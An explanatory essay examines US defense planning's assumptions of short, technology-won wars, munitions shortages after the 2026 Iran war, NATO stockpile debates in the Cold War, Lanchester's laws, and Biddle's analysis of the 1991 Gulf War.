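# American military planning for short wars won by technology, and the challenge from China and Russia

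## What American planners assumed, and why it matters

Since the end of the Cold War, the United States has mostly built its armed forces, weapons stocks and arms factories for short wars in which better technology would make up for smaller numbers. *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, estimates that the war with Iran, a middle power, used up about half of the American Patriot and THAAD missiles and about a third of the Tomahawks. That war began on February 28, 2026. Enough missiles remained to keep fighting Iran, but American forces would need the same types for a war with China. Restoring stocks even to their prewar level will take one to four years, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds*.

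President Trump maintains that the inventories are "in very good shape", as KQ2 reported, but *DOD Munitions*, published in November 2026 by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the shortages as persistent. It notes that a Pentagon official had testified to them in 2025, before the war. So the most expensive armed forces in the world were already short of missiles, and 39 days of bombing and air defense reduced their stocks further. They were short partly because of what planners had expected a war to be like.

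### Three assumptions

Christian Brose, a former Senate staff director, told Douthat (2026), in *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, that for 30 or 40 years Americans assumed they would enter any war with superior technology, the war would end quickly, and they would fire few weapons and lose few ships and planes. They therefore bought what Pentagon jargon calls exquisite weapons, which are highly capable, expensive and slow to produce. Brose had made the same argument to Schneider, in *Serious or Not*, before the Iran war. He is president and chief strategy officer of Anduril, a company that sells autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

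These assumptions are worth examining separately because evidence against one may not count against the others, even though they sound like a single idea when summarized together.

The short-war assumption is that a war will be decided within days, weeks or a few months, and that both sides will fight it with the weapons they already have. A second, separate assumption is that technology can substitute for numbers, so a few accurate weapons can replace many inaccurate ones, or a small force with good sensors can beat a large one without them. A third is that the United States will keep its technological lead. The strongest form of this third assumption is technological dominance, a lead in sensors, weapons and networks large enough to decide battles against a more numerous enemy.

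In a hypothetical war between two countries, Northland has better missiles than Southland and sinks its fleet in a week. Southland refuses to negotiate and keeps firing from hidden launchers for two years, even though Northland never loses its technological lead. In a second hypothetical war, Southland's missiles are as good as Northland's, and Northland loses quickly because Southland seizes an island in ten days, before Northland's ships arrive.

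A technological lead may also fail to make up for smaller numbers. If Northland has 100 defensive missiles that never miss and Southland sends 300 cheap drones, 200 drones get through even though Northland has better technology. Technology can replace numbers without giving either country a lead. If both countries have equally good guided missiles, each can destroy with one missile a bridge that used to take dozens of bombs.

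Chris Dougherty described a danger similar to the seized island in *Why America Needs a New Way of War* (2019), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He warned that China or Russia might seize key objectives before the United States could respond, then offer to negotiate while threatening to escalate. Both are near-peer rivals, states whose forces can match American ones in some areas or regions. Dougherty and Brose both think that post-Cold War planning went wrong, but their fears differ somewhat. Against a ten-day seizure, a planner would first want forces nearby and ready to fight, because a deep stock of missiles in Nevada would arrive too late. In a two-year war, that stock and the factory that replenishes it would matter most.

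Cheap autonomous weapons would answer part of Brose's complaint by giving the United States many more machines, but they do not settle the question about numbers either. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that Western countries already put too much faith in unmanned systems and too little in large numbers of troops. If that is right, an army could buy enormous numbers of drones and still be short of soldiers.

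### Missiles, attrition and the length of a war

A precision-guided munition is a bomb, shell or missile that steers itself to a chosen target. These weapons differ greatly in price and in what they require of the user. At the cheap end is the JDAM, a guidance kit that makes an ordinary bomb precise, as Small Wars Journal (2026) explains. CSIS rates it equal to the Tomahawk cruise missile in precision and explosive power, but it has a shorter range. A Tomahawk covers the distance by itself, while an aircraft has to carry the JDAM over enemy territory. The United States has plenty of JDAMs, so it could still attack if it ran short of Tomahawks, but it would have to send more pilots within reach of enemy air defenses. That is tolerable against some enemies but might be ruinous against China.

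Interceptors are missiles that destroy incoming missiles, aircraft or drones. Patriot and THAAD interceptors launch from the ground, and the Navy's SM-6 launches from ships. The attacker determines how quickly they are used, because the defender must either fire more interceptors at a larger attack or let some of it through.

Attrition means wearing an enemy down by destroying its people and equipment faster than it can replace them. A protracted war, one that outlasts the forces and stocks each side started with, usually becomes a war of attrition. Monthly production then comes to matter more than what each side owned on the first day.

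A short campaign is also different from a short war. A campaign is a series of operations with one aim, such as destroying an air force or taking a capital. A war goes on until both sides stop fighting, so the side that wins a campaign cannot end the war alone. The bombing of Iran lasted 39 days before a ceasefire, but in November *Munition Inventories* (Park 2026) still described a president who was considering whether to resume the war.

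The number of missiles a war uses depends on the rate of fire as well as the war's length. A force that fires ten missiles a day for 400 days uses 4,000, as does one that fires a hundred a day for 40 days. This makes the Iran war a poor example for critics of the short-war assumption. It lasted 39 days, well within what the assumption allows, and the missiles did not run out. The shortage is in what remains for a larger war afterward, and CSIS reports that analysts had judged the stocks too small for a war with a peer rival even before the first strike on Iran.

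### From strategy to arsenal

In theory, American defense planning follows a fixed order, from strategy to budgets. The president issues a National Security Strategy, the secretary of defense a National Defense Strategy, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, a National Military Strategy. Officials at the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration has also called the Department of War since 2025) then choose scenarios, which are detailed imaginary wars, set some years ahead, that planners can use to test a force.

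*Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (Fitzsimmons 2019), a U.S. Army War College monograph, describes how the Defense Department divided the work of developing scenarios under a system it created in 2002. Civilians in the policy office selected the scenarios and wrote down the enemy's intentions, the American objectives and the major assumptions. The chairman's staff worked out how American forces would fight and which units they would need. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied assessments of the enemy, and an office of analysts turned all of this material into data for war games and computer simulations. The services (the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps) contributed at every stage.

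The force-planning construct is the official statement of how many wars, and of what kind, the armed forces must be able to fight at once. It is made up of combinations of scenarios, and the best-known example is "two regional wars". A construct of this form need not specify how long the wars would last. Brose, whose argument relies heavily on this omission, told Douthat that the goal was two regional wars and later one, with "nothing said about the duration".

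*The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process*, a RAND Corporation study by Mazarr, Best and colleagues (2019), reached a related conclusion. It found that a few major assumptions can change the required force enormously, and that planners often misunderstand these assumptions or leave them unacknowledged. Its examples are warning time, the number of wars at once, transport, and the enemy's way of fighting. The length of the war is not among them, though the list was not presented as complete.

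The strategies then feed into the Defense Planning Guidance, which each part of the department uses to draw up a five-year funding plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The first year of that plan becomes a budget request to Congress. Planners also work in the other direction, starting with the forces and money they have. Where the affordable force falls short of the one the scenarios call for, Mazarr and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of the risk that planners knowingly accept. They add that the United States has arguably never had a force able to meet the full range of its scenarios.

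An assumption in planning guidance can affect American forces for decades. If officials assume a short war in the guidance they write in 2026, that assumption will shape the budget for fiscal year 2029, because the budget cycle starts more than two years before the money is spent. Munitions take another two to four years to arrive after the Pentagon signs a contract, so the first missiles would come in around 2031 to 2033. Ships and aircraft from the same budget would serve for about 30 years, so ships chosen on the 2026 assumption would still be in service in the 2060s.

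Institutional habit adds to this. Fitzsimmons writes that before the 2002 reform, the department derived its requirements mostly from two imagined wars, one with Iraq and one with North Korea. The reform aimed to widen the range of scenarios but had limited success, and many participants came to believe that the services used elaborate scenario analysis to justify programs they already wanted. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense research group, found much the same in the four big reviews that followed 1993. Each review added new missions to the two invasions, which let the services defend what they were already buying. But the same study found that budget cuts and the demands of real operations seem to have changed the forces more than any new planning policy did, so the assumptions in strategy documents may not be the strongest influence on an arsenal.

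### The dispute over the short-war assumption

Brose thinks the assumption was a mistake. He told the historian Andrew Roberts (2026) that it was out of line with American history, since every American war had been to some extent a war of attrition, production and loss. That is too strong, because the fighting in the 1991 Gulf War lasted about six weeks, but the Civil War, both world wars, Korea and Vietnam fit his description. He concludes that the United States needs a "high-low mix", in which large numbers of cheaper and often autonomous weapons supplement the most advanced and expensive ones. Brose's company, Anduril, makes such cheaper weapons, which is a reason to discount his argument somewhat.

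Others besides Brose have made this diagnosis. Dougherty, writing from a think tank seven years earlier, traced American planning to an abnormal period of unchallenged dominance. In *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China* (John, 2026), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the missile shortage goes back decades, to an arsenal of systems that are "exquisite, expensive, and hard to produce".

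The assumption that wars would be short explains how few of these weapons the Pentagon later bought, and how slowly, better than it explains their design. Brose says that companies designed the weapons on this assumption, which was so apparent in the 1990s, but he also says that many of them are as old as he is, or older. Tomahawk and Patriot both date from the Cold War, when the United States was preparing to fight the Soviet Union and wanted large stocks. Later thinking may have influenced their newer versions, but the assumption of short wars can hardly explain the original designs.

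Others regard planning for short wars as a sensible bet under a limited budget. After 1991 the likely enemies were Iraq and North Korea, and CSIS notes that planners expected wars against them to be relatively short and to need far fewer munitions than a war with the Soviet Union. Recent history gave some support to this expectation. An essay on The Republic of Agora (2025) lists the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967, 1973 and 1982, the India-Pakistan war of 1971 and the war between China and Vietnam in 1979, all of which were brief despite heavy losses. If a long war never comes, a missile bought for it stays in a bunker until it expires, while a ship bought with the same money is visible for 30 years and may help to deter an enemy. On this view, keeping a thin stockpile allowed the United States to have more ships and aircraft, and for two decades the drawback seemed small.

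Whether it was wise to plan for short wars depends a great deal on what planners meant to do if a war ran long. Brose recalls that senior leaders a decade ago expected to build weapons quickly once a war began. That would have been a reasonable hedge if factories had spare capacity, because a country that can quickly increase production needs a smaller stockpile. But industry had restructured itself for efficient peacetime production, and the prevailing view was that spare capacity was wasteful. The United States saved money on both stockpiles and spare capacity, although having less of one made it need more of the other. Brose's example is the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, on which spending doubled between fiscal years 2016 and 2026 while production rose by only 14 percent.

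It is also debatable when the bet stopped being sensible. CSIS puts the first change in expectations in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, and says the need for larger stocks became clear and pressing only in 2022. Between those years, critics such as Dougherty were pointing to the underlying problem.

Another view is that the United States never wholly held the short-war assumption. It kept large stocks for much of the Cold War. The force-planning construct of 2010, as Fitzsimmons describes it, rested on three alternative futures, each with several conflicts spread over a decade. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a decade can hold several short wars. Budget decisions support the view better. When money was tight, the services cut munitions first, even though they recognized their importance. An officer who thinks a war might last two years may still choose a destroyer over missiles,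 and the resulting stockpile would be as thin as if the officer had expected a short war.

Comparing what the Pentagon calculated it needed, known as the total munitions requirement, with what it bought could help tell the two apart. A low requirement would point to the assumption, while a high requirement with low purchases would point to the budget. The department has made this comparison difficult. GAO found no overarching plan linking the requirement to production and funding, and the requirement did not drive the Army's increase in production of 155-millimeter artillery shells.

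## NATO and the Warsaw Pact: how long a war, and what could replace numbers

Comparing the munitions planners wanted with the ones they bought is easier for the 1970s and 1980s than for today, because many of the papers from those decades are now public. Planners then were preparing for a war in Central Europe between NATO, the alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Western Europe, and the Warsaw Pact, which joined the Soviet Union to its Eastern European allies. The Pact had far more tanks. American policy in the early 1970s was to be able to fight for 90 days without nuclear weapons. The European governments expected the non-nuclear stage of the war to last a few days and regarded 30 days of supplies as ample.

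### Ninety days or a few

In December 1967, NATO adopted a strategy known as MC 14/3, the number of the paper that contained it. NATO would repel a limited attack with conventional forces. If those failed, it would turn to tactical nuclear weapons, which had shorter ranges and were meant for the battlefield, while the United States threatened targets inside the Soviet Union. MC 14/3 left open how long the conventional stage should last, and each government chose the interpretation that suited it. In a 1973 summary, staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defense policy, called it "a broad ambiguous document".

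President Nixon directed that American forces and stocks should last about 90 days against a full-scale attack, with priority for whatever could fight in the first 30. A secret study by several government departments, *US NATO Policies and Programs* (1973), explains this figure. Supporters of the 90-day figure thought that within that time the two sides would reach a settlement, the Soviet offensive would run out of strength, or somebody would use nuclear weapons. They thought neither the Americans nor their allies would fight for years to recover lost ground, as they had in the Second World War, so it made sense to spend on the first weeks at the expense of later ones.

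Others, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered that nobody could predict how long or how intense the war would be. If NATO could not keep fighting, they argued, the enemy could gain an advantage just by continuing the war. The National Security Council staff suspected that the chiefs had another motive, the fear of losing the many Army support units and naval forces that would contribute little to a 90-day war.

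A ninety-day war was long only by European standards. It counts as a short war in the council's summary and fits within the "few months" of the short-war assumption. The Americans disagreed among themselves about whether to plan for an end to the war.

The allies had their own reasons to plan for a war lasting only days. The war would be fought on their soil, and a long conventional war there might ruin them as thoroughly as a nuclear one. They also expected to lose it. By their estimates, NATO's ground forces had at most half the combat power of the Pact's, and the Pact could reach the Rhine in five to seven days. They therefore saw large stocks as not only useless but harmful. Such stocks would suggest to Moscow that NATO was willing to keep a war conventional, which would weaken the nuclear threat meant to prevent war, and big depots near the border might look like preparations to attack.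 So the allies spent their money on units that could fight on the first day. As of May 1973, Washington had not told them about the 90-day requirement.

James Schlesinger, still awaiting Senate confirmation as defense secretary, went to Brussels the next month to change their minds. *NATO*, a draft chapter of the official history of the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) by the OSD Historical Office, sets out his case. He argued that nuclear parity had made an American threat to answer tanks with nuclear missiles hard to believe, because each superpower could now destroy the other. If Soviet leaders doubted the threat, they might exploit NATO's conventional weakness by attacking or bullying. An army that could hold for months would remove the temptation and give the president an alternative to starting a nuclear war.

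He also thought NATO could afford this. It already spent more on arms than the Pact did, and a defender with fairly cheap antitank missiles could blunt an attack by expensive tanks. He asked for more of those missiles, shelters for aircraft, and larger stocks than the Pact's, which he estimated would last about 30 days. He warned that Congress would not keep paying for a large army in Europe if NATO planned only for a short war.

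The West German, British, Dutch and Belgian ministers all disapproved of the speech, which came hours after a NATO intelligence briefing had raised the estimates of Soviet strength. In August, Britain's Lord Carrington told Schlesinger that the presence of American troops was enough by itself to deter the Soviets. Schlesinger said he preferred to base deterrence on the ability to fight. Neither could prove his case, because both were guessing what would deter Soviet leaders.

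Better estimates of the military balance might have narrowed the gap, but each side's estimates supported the policy it preferred. Schlesinger accused the allies of inflating the Pact's strength so that a conventional defense would look hopeless and they could avoid paying for one. His own department's civilian analysts produced lower estimates by assuming that many Pact divisions would need 30 to 84 days to become fully effective, and that the Pact would hold others back as replacements. A reviewer at the National Security Council calculated that these assumptions reduced 84 enemy divisions to 45 on the first day of the war. The reviewer wondered, in effect, whether "we are assuming away the problem", which seems a fair worry.

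During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the United States sent Israel tanks from its own stocks in Europe. By the end of 1975, its reserve tanks there had fallen from 498 to 41, and the tanks it kept for crews who would fly in during a crisis had fallen from 591 to 347. According to the OSD Historical Office, this made Schlesinger's complaints look hypocritical to the allies. The war also set off an oil shock and a recession, and the British, Dutch and Italians planned defense cuts. Even West Germany, which agreed with him about the need for strong conventional forces, refused to prepare for a long war, and NATO never adopted his plan.

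Some Americans also stopped supporting the commitment to a long war. GAO's *Defending Europe Against a Conventional Attack* (1980) summarizes an argument that the United States could no longer find enough soldiers without a draft and should give up that commitment for "a more realistic short-war policy".

### What the depots held

Each NATO country chose its own rate of fire when it calculated how many days its stocks would last, so nobody could be sure how long an ally's army could keep up with its neighbor's. In 1973 the allies had not yet met even their 30-day stock goals. The United States was building toward a 90-day stock at its own intense rates of fire, but it had critical shortages of some of the newest air munitions.

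NATO agreed on new stock goals in 1978. *NATO Acquisition Strategy* (Fabrie, 1988), a paper for the National Defense University, reported that the United States had mostly exceeded them and that none of the allies had reached them. In 1984, Senator Sam Nunn had proposed withdrawing 90,000 American troops over three years if the allies kept falling short, but the proposal failed.

Charles Groover, who had spent 15 years on logistics and budget planning at the Pentagon, assessed NATO's supplies in an expert paper for GAO's *NATO-Warsaw Pact Conventional Force Balance* (1988). His benchmark was 45 days of modern munitions and 60 days of older ones. American forces in Europe had far less than 45 days of modern munitions. They probably had 60 days of many older types, though often in the wrong places. Air-to-air missiles would run out within a week or two, and many kinds of ground equipment had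 almost no replacements for losses, while the allies were significantly worse supplied than the Americans.

General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander, said in the mid-1980s that he could fight for a week or ten days before he would have to ask for nuclear weapons. His estimate reflected shortages of support troops as well as ammunition.

Newly produced ammunition would have arrived too late. GAO's *Methods Used for Determining Conventional Ammunition Requirements (Unclassified Digest)* (1977) had already warned that resupply from production would take twice as long as planners estimated. Groover thought that output from expanded production would take at least about four months to reach Europe after the decision to order it. Joseph Heiser, a retired Army general writing in the same GAO volume, thought that industry would need 12 to 18 months to reach the required rate, while reserves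 would last no more than six months.

The Pact may have been able to fight for less time than NATO feared. The standard intelligence estimate was that it had enough munitions for two to three months. In the mid-1980s Pentagon analysts reworked that estimate by varying the share of forces in combat, the rate of fire and the stocks held back for the Chinese border, and got results from about one month to two and a half. By those figures, NATO would have outlasted the Pact if it had really had 90 days of supplies. This partly supports Schlesinger's belief that the goal was within reach, although the data came from satellite photographs of storage sheds and guesses about what was in them.

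The Reagan administration rejected the short-war assumption outright, at least on paper. In his public report to Congress in February 1982, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it a fallacy and argued that an enemy who expected to outlast the United States would be harder to deter. The classified Defense Guidance he signed the next month is better known for its nuclear section. Richard Halloran, the reporter who broke the story of the guidance, recalls in *Protracted Nuclear War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) that it allowed for the possibility of even a nuclear war being protracted and ordered the armed forces to prepare for one. The objectives he lists set no number of days for a conventional war. Under them, American forces were to deny the Soviet Union victory "at any level of conflict" and force it to end the war early, on terms favorable to the United States.

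Spending on munitions and spare parts rose in the early 1980s, but not by enough to support the doctrine. According to Groover, the number of days American forces could fight did not rise in proportion, because prices climbed and the forces grew. Fabrie notes that in 1984 Weinberger was still telling Congress that ammunition was among NATO's most critical shortfalls.

The Americans and the Europeans both had small ammunition stocks, but for different reasons. The Europeans wanted little because they assumed a short war, while the American services wanted a great deal but did not buy it. Groover remembers that around 1970 his office spent half of each year resisting the services' demands for higher stock goals and the other half trying to get them to pay for the goals they already had. The services put divisions, ships and aircraft first because an enemy could see them, and they expected to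 get money for ammunition in a crisis. Sometimes they asked why they should stock up for months when the allies would run out in a week. The allies said the Americans would resupply them.

### The two offset strategies

NATO's other answer to the Pact's numbers was better weapons. An offset strategy is a plan to make up for an enemy's greater numbers with superior technology, and the first one was nuclear. In 1952 NATO set a goal of about 96 divisions, which its members soon found they could not afford. According to an official history from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1986), the United States put atomic striking power ahead of balanced conventional forces under President Eisenhower's New Look. A few bombers and battlefield warheads would substitute for the missing divisions. This plan depended on an American nuclear lead, which was gone by the time Schlesinger went to Brussels.

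Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, and William Perry, who ran the Pentagon's research, looked to sensors, computers and guided weapons to replace numbers. They wanted to counter the Soviet doctrine of attacking in waves. The first wave would wear down the defenders, and fresh divisions from farther east would then break through. If NATO could hit those divisions on the road, the troops at the front would have fewer enemies to face at once.

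Assault Breaker, which the Pentagon's advanced research agency began in 1978, was the most direct attempt to make up for smaller numbers with technology. An aircraft flying behind NATO's lines would use radar to pick out columns of vehicles moving far behind the enemy's. A ground station would use the radar tracks to launch a missile at a column and correct the missile's course as the column moved. Above the column, the missile would release small guided munitions, each searching for its own tank. In a 1982 test, five of them hit five parked tanks. The Pentagon never fielded Assault Breaker as a single system, but the JSTARS radar aircraft and the Army's ATACMS missile both grew out of it.

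Stealth aircraft would deal with the air defenses in between. Their shape and materials send less of a radar's energy back to it. This is hard to engineer because a radar's detection range varies only with the fourth root of the echo's strength, so cutting the range to a tenth requires an echo 10,000 times weaker. The first stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, entered service in 1983.

In 1982 the U.S. Army adopted AirLand Battle, a doctrine for using such weapons. It called for commanders to strike the waves in the rear while fighting the one in front of them. NATO approved its own version, follow-on forces attack, in 1984. That year Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, said the new weapons were bringing conventional arms closer to weapons of mass destruction in their effect.

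But NATO had few of the weapons meant to substitute for numbers. In 1973 the allies had not decided to buy any laser-guided bombs, according to *US NATO Policies and Programs*, and 15 years later Groover found that modern munitions were still in the shortest supply. John Collins, another contributor to the GAO volume, pointed to gaps in the up-to-the-minute intelligence needed to attack moving columns.

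### How much better a weapon has to be

The usual arithmetic of quality against quantity comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published it in 1914. Suppose Blue has $B$ tanks and Red has $R$. Each Blue tank destroys $b$ Red tanks an hour, and each Red tank destroys $r$ Blue ones. Red then loses $bB$ tanks an hour and Blue loses $rR$. The fight is even if both sides lose the same fraction of what they have:

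$$\frac{bB}{R}=\frac{rR}{B}, \quad \text{or} \quad bB^2=rR^2$$

Under the square law, a force's strength is the quality of its weapons times the square of their number. Numbers count twice because the larger side has more guns firing and also gives the enemy more targets to work through.

If Blue has 1,000 tanks and Red has 3,000 equally good ones, Red has nine times Blue's strength and destroys all of Blue's tanks while losing only about 170. If Blue's tanks are three times as effective as Red's, Red still wins, with roughly 2,450 left. Blue matches Red only if its tanks are nine times as effective. In an hour, Red's 3,000 tanks might then destroy 30 of Blue's, and Blue's 1,000 might destroy 90 of Red's, so each side would lose 3 percent of its force.

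The ninefold advantage is in the ratio of $b$ to $r$, so a side can achieve it with a gun nine times as good, or with a tank that kills three times as fast and is a third as easy to kill.

The smaller side needs less of an advantage in effectiveness under the linear law, which applies when both sides fire into an area without seeing individual targets, as artillery often does. A larger force fills the area more densely and loses more to the same fire, which cancels one of its two advantages. The even point becomes $bB=rR$, and Blue's 1,000 tanks need to be only three times as effective. The linear law also applies where the ground lets only a few tanks from each side fight at a time, as in a mountain pass. The square law suits aimed fire in the open, where every weapon is in range and crews can move on to a new target as soon as they have destroyed the last one.

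Central Europe had open plains, but also forests, hills and sprawling towns. Which law came closer to describing the fighting depended largely on how many Pact divisions could get into the line at once, and *US NATO Policies and Programs* admitted that this was a matter of judgment.

The square law also explains what planners hoped to gain from striking the rear. If Red's 3,000 tanks arrive in three waves of 1,000, and Blue destroys each wave before the next arrives, Blue has to beat a strength of $1{,}000^2$ three times instead of $3{,}000^2$ once. Blue's tanks then need to be only three times as good as Red's, rather than nine times. Delaying the second and third waves would help Blue as much as tripling the quality of all its tanks, provided the delay lasts until the first wave is beaten.

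Battle data support these laws only weakly. In 1954 J. H. Engel fitted the square law to the battle of Iwo Jima and got a close match, but he had daily casualty figures for only one side. In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes tested the laws with much better data, from the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. None of the laws fitted well, and with suitable coefficients each did about as well as the others. The factor of nine is therefore better read as a warning that modest superiority may not be enough than as a forecast of any actual battle.

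The quality figures that go into the formula are no firmer. In 1973 Pentagon analysts assumed that a defender could hold off an attacker 1.4 times as strong. Under the square law, this means that defending doubles a force's effectiveness, since $1.4^2$ is about two. But the analysts themselves called the historical evidence for the defender's advantage "limited and poorly documented". In a 1988 paper for GAO, Leonard Sullivan and colleagues found that NATO had no accepted method of weighing quality. They mention a Soviet offer to trade somewhere between 20 and 40 tanks for each NATO aircraft, and ask what the ratio should be.

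Lanchester's equations also assume that nobody runs out of ammunition, which was a large assumption for NATO. They measure quality as a rate of destruction, which doesn't account for the size of the stockpile. If it takes two missiles to destroy a tank, Blue needs 6,000 missiles to destroy Red's 3,000 tanks, however quickly its crews can fire them. A tank or aircraft that was worth nine of the enemy's may be worth very little once its ammunition runs out.

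The Pact dissolved in 1991 without fighting NATO, so none of this was tested in war. We don't know whether Rogers would have asked for nuclear weapons on the tenth day, or whether the allied governments would have agreed. It is just as uncertain whether NATO would have used the weeks of warning its plans relied on. Groover expected a series of ambiguous incidents, and politicians reluctant to call up reserves over any one of them. We also don't know whether a radar aircraft could have tracked columns through Poland while Soviet fighters hunted it. American forces first used the new weapons on a large scale in 1991 against Iraq, a much weaker enemy than the one they were designed for.

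## The wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The United States and its allies then spent nearly six months moving troops, aircraft and supplies into the region, and Iraq did almost nothing to stop them. The allies started bombing on January 17, 1991, and the fighting ended on February 28. Aircraft attacked throughout those 43 days, while the main ground offensive took only the last 100 hours.

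The defense analyst Stephen Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, counts only 240 deaths among the 795,000 coalition troops in the 1991 war. That is fewer than one in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Even the best published forecast of casualties was about three times too high. Most were more than ten times too high, and some official ones were reportedly more than 200 times too high.

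According to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), the United States had about 1,600 combat aircraft in the war. Each day they dropped 85 percent of the average daily tonnage that the United States had dropped on Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Guided weapons made up only 8 percent of the tonnage but 84 percent of the cost. An unguided bomb cost $649 on average, and a laser-guided one more than $30,000.

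H. R. McMaster (2003), in *Crack in the Foundation*, recalls that reporters did not witness the close fighting on the ground, so the public mostly saw videos of guided bombs hitting buildings and of Iraqi conscripts surrendering.

### The revolution in military affairs

Many officers and analysts decided that they had seen a "revolution in military affairs". In 1994, the defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich described such a revolution as a time when new technologies, ways of operating and kinds of organization combine to change fundamentally how wars are fought. Tomes (2004) notes that planners had dropped an earlier term because it seemed too focused on technology, but McMaster found that the emphasis stayed on technology.

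Biddle set out to test the claim that long-range precision strikes would dominate future wars. Armies would no longer need to break through a front with tanks, because the side with better information could find the enemy's important targets and destroy them from a distance. John Warden, who had led the planning of the air campaign, called this "hyper-war" and argued that Iraq's cause was hopeless after a week of bombing. McMaster answers that the Iraqi army left Kuwait only after four more weeks of bombing and a large ground offensive.

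If Warden was right, wars would be short because the side with better sensors could disable its enemy almost at once, and that side would need few weapons because it would waste few. The Pentagon cited the performance of stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs when it drew up its 1993 force plan. One lesson Chinese officers took from the 1991 war, according to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), was the need to dominate the electromagnetic spectrum. Later air campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo strengthened American confidence. Local ground forces were fighting in both places, but Malkasian observes in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that this did little to weaken the belief that the United States could get what it wanted largely through air power.

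### Why the coalition lost so few people

Bombing does not seem to have decided the war before the ground offensive, because many Iraqi tanks survived with crews willing to fight. Biddle found that about 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armored vehicles were left. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, had lost less than a quarter of its tanks. Many conscripts at the border gave up quickly, but the Guard fought back. Biddle estimates that between 600 and 2,000 tanks actively resisted, compared with the fewer than 500 that the German army had in Normandy in July 1944.

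Better American tanks alone do not explain the result either. The two Marine divisions mostly used M60A1s, 1960s tanks that lacked the newer guns, armor and thermal sights of the Army's tanks, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, American units with the modern M1A1 almost always lost to a well-trained opposing force that simulated the Soviet-designed T-72, the best tank Iraq had.

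Biddle's main evidence comes from the Battle of 73 Easting. On February 26, in a sandstorm, McMaster, then a captain, led nine M1 tanks and twelve Bradley fighting vehicles into a Republican Guard position. In about 40 minutes they hit 37 T-72s and 32 other armored vehicles. By the end of the battle, McMaster's troop and its neighbors had destroyed 113 armored vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

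The Iraqis had made this much easier. They had parked their tanks behind loose piles of sand, which could not stop a shell and were the only visible features in the flat desert. Their forward observers failed to warn them that the Americans were coming. After weeks of air raids, many crews were outside their vehicles, and some apparently took the first explosions for another raid and ran to their shelters.

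The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, and the Army reconstructed the battle in a computer simulation and reran it under different conditions. Biddle chose runs that corrected two Iraqi mistakes, their poor positions and their lack of warning. Other runs took away the Americans' control of the air or their thermal sights, which detect heat through darkness and dust. In one run, the American vehicles arrived strung out instead of together. The real attacking force had 68 armored vehicles.

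| American advantages | Iraqi positions | Iraqi warning | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (as in the real battle) | Poor | None | 2 |
| All | Dug in | None | 5 |
| All | Poor | Given | About 2 |
| All | Dug in | Given | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor | None | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor | Given | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor | None | 40 |
| All, but vehicles strung out | Poor | None | More than 25 |

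Digging in the Iraqi tanks properly raised American losses by three vehicles, and warning their crews hardly raised losses at all. If the two corrections worked independently, the Americans should have lost about five vehicles when both were made, but they lost almost 50. A tank that is properly dug in stays below ground until its crew sees a target, so a thermal sight has nothing to detect at long range. With a warning, the crews are back in their tanks before the attack. If the Iraqis corrected only one of these mistakes, the Americans could still win by exploiting the other.

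Technology also made more difference in some runs than in others. Without thermal sights, the Americans lost 14 more vehicles when the Iraqis had no warning and about 37 more when they did.

In the simulated version of the real battle, the Americans destroyed 43 Iraqi vehicles for each one they lost. Against Iraqis who made neither mistake, they destroyed about 30 in total and lost almost 50, though each side had the same tanks in both simulations. These results are hard to reconcile with Lanchester's equations, which treat a tank's quality as a fixed number.

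Biddle concluded that skill and technology had multiplied each other's effects. New weapons did much more damage than old ones to armies that made mistakes, so they widened the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changed little between two skilled ones. The United States could therefore expect more victories with few losses over armies like Iraq's, but planners who based their expectations on 1991 might badly underestimate what defeating a better army would require.

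*Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle's 1997 reply to critics, explains that the software gives every soldier American levels of skill unless the analyst programs in a mistake. In the run in which the Americans lost almost 50 vehicles, the enemy was therefore in effect an American-quality unit with Iraqi equipment, and few countries have one. An enemy that made only one of the two mistakes still lost badly. A believer in the revolution could fairly reply that every real army makes mistakes, so an army with a lead as wide as America's in 1991 would beat almost anybody. The runs with less American technology matter more for a war against a near-peer rival, because in those runs the Americans took heavy losses even when the enemy was in the Iraqis' poor positions.

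Daryl Press, another analyst, thought Biddle had made the victory sound too fragile. As Biddle summarizes the argument, Press held that either superior skill or superior technology alone was enough to produce a rout. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with older equipment beat back an Iraqi attack without loss, which suggested that skill was enough. At Wadi Al Batin, Iraqi tanks fired at M1s from close range and could not get through their armor, which suggested that technology was enough.

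Biddle objected to both examples. The Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, and defenders have often repelled clumsy attacks with few losses. But most of the coalition's fighting involved attacking prepared positions, which normally brings much heavier losses. At Wadi Al Batin, at least 76 T-72s scored between four and eleven hits at point-blank range, so the battle was a poor test of the technology against skilled gunners. The Iraqis also knocked out four M1s there, so the tank was not invulnerable.

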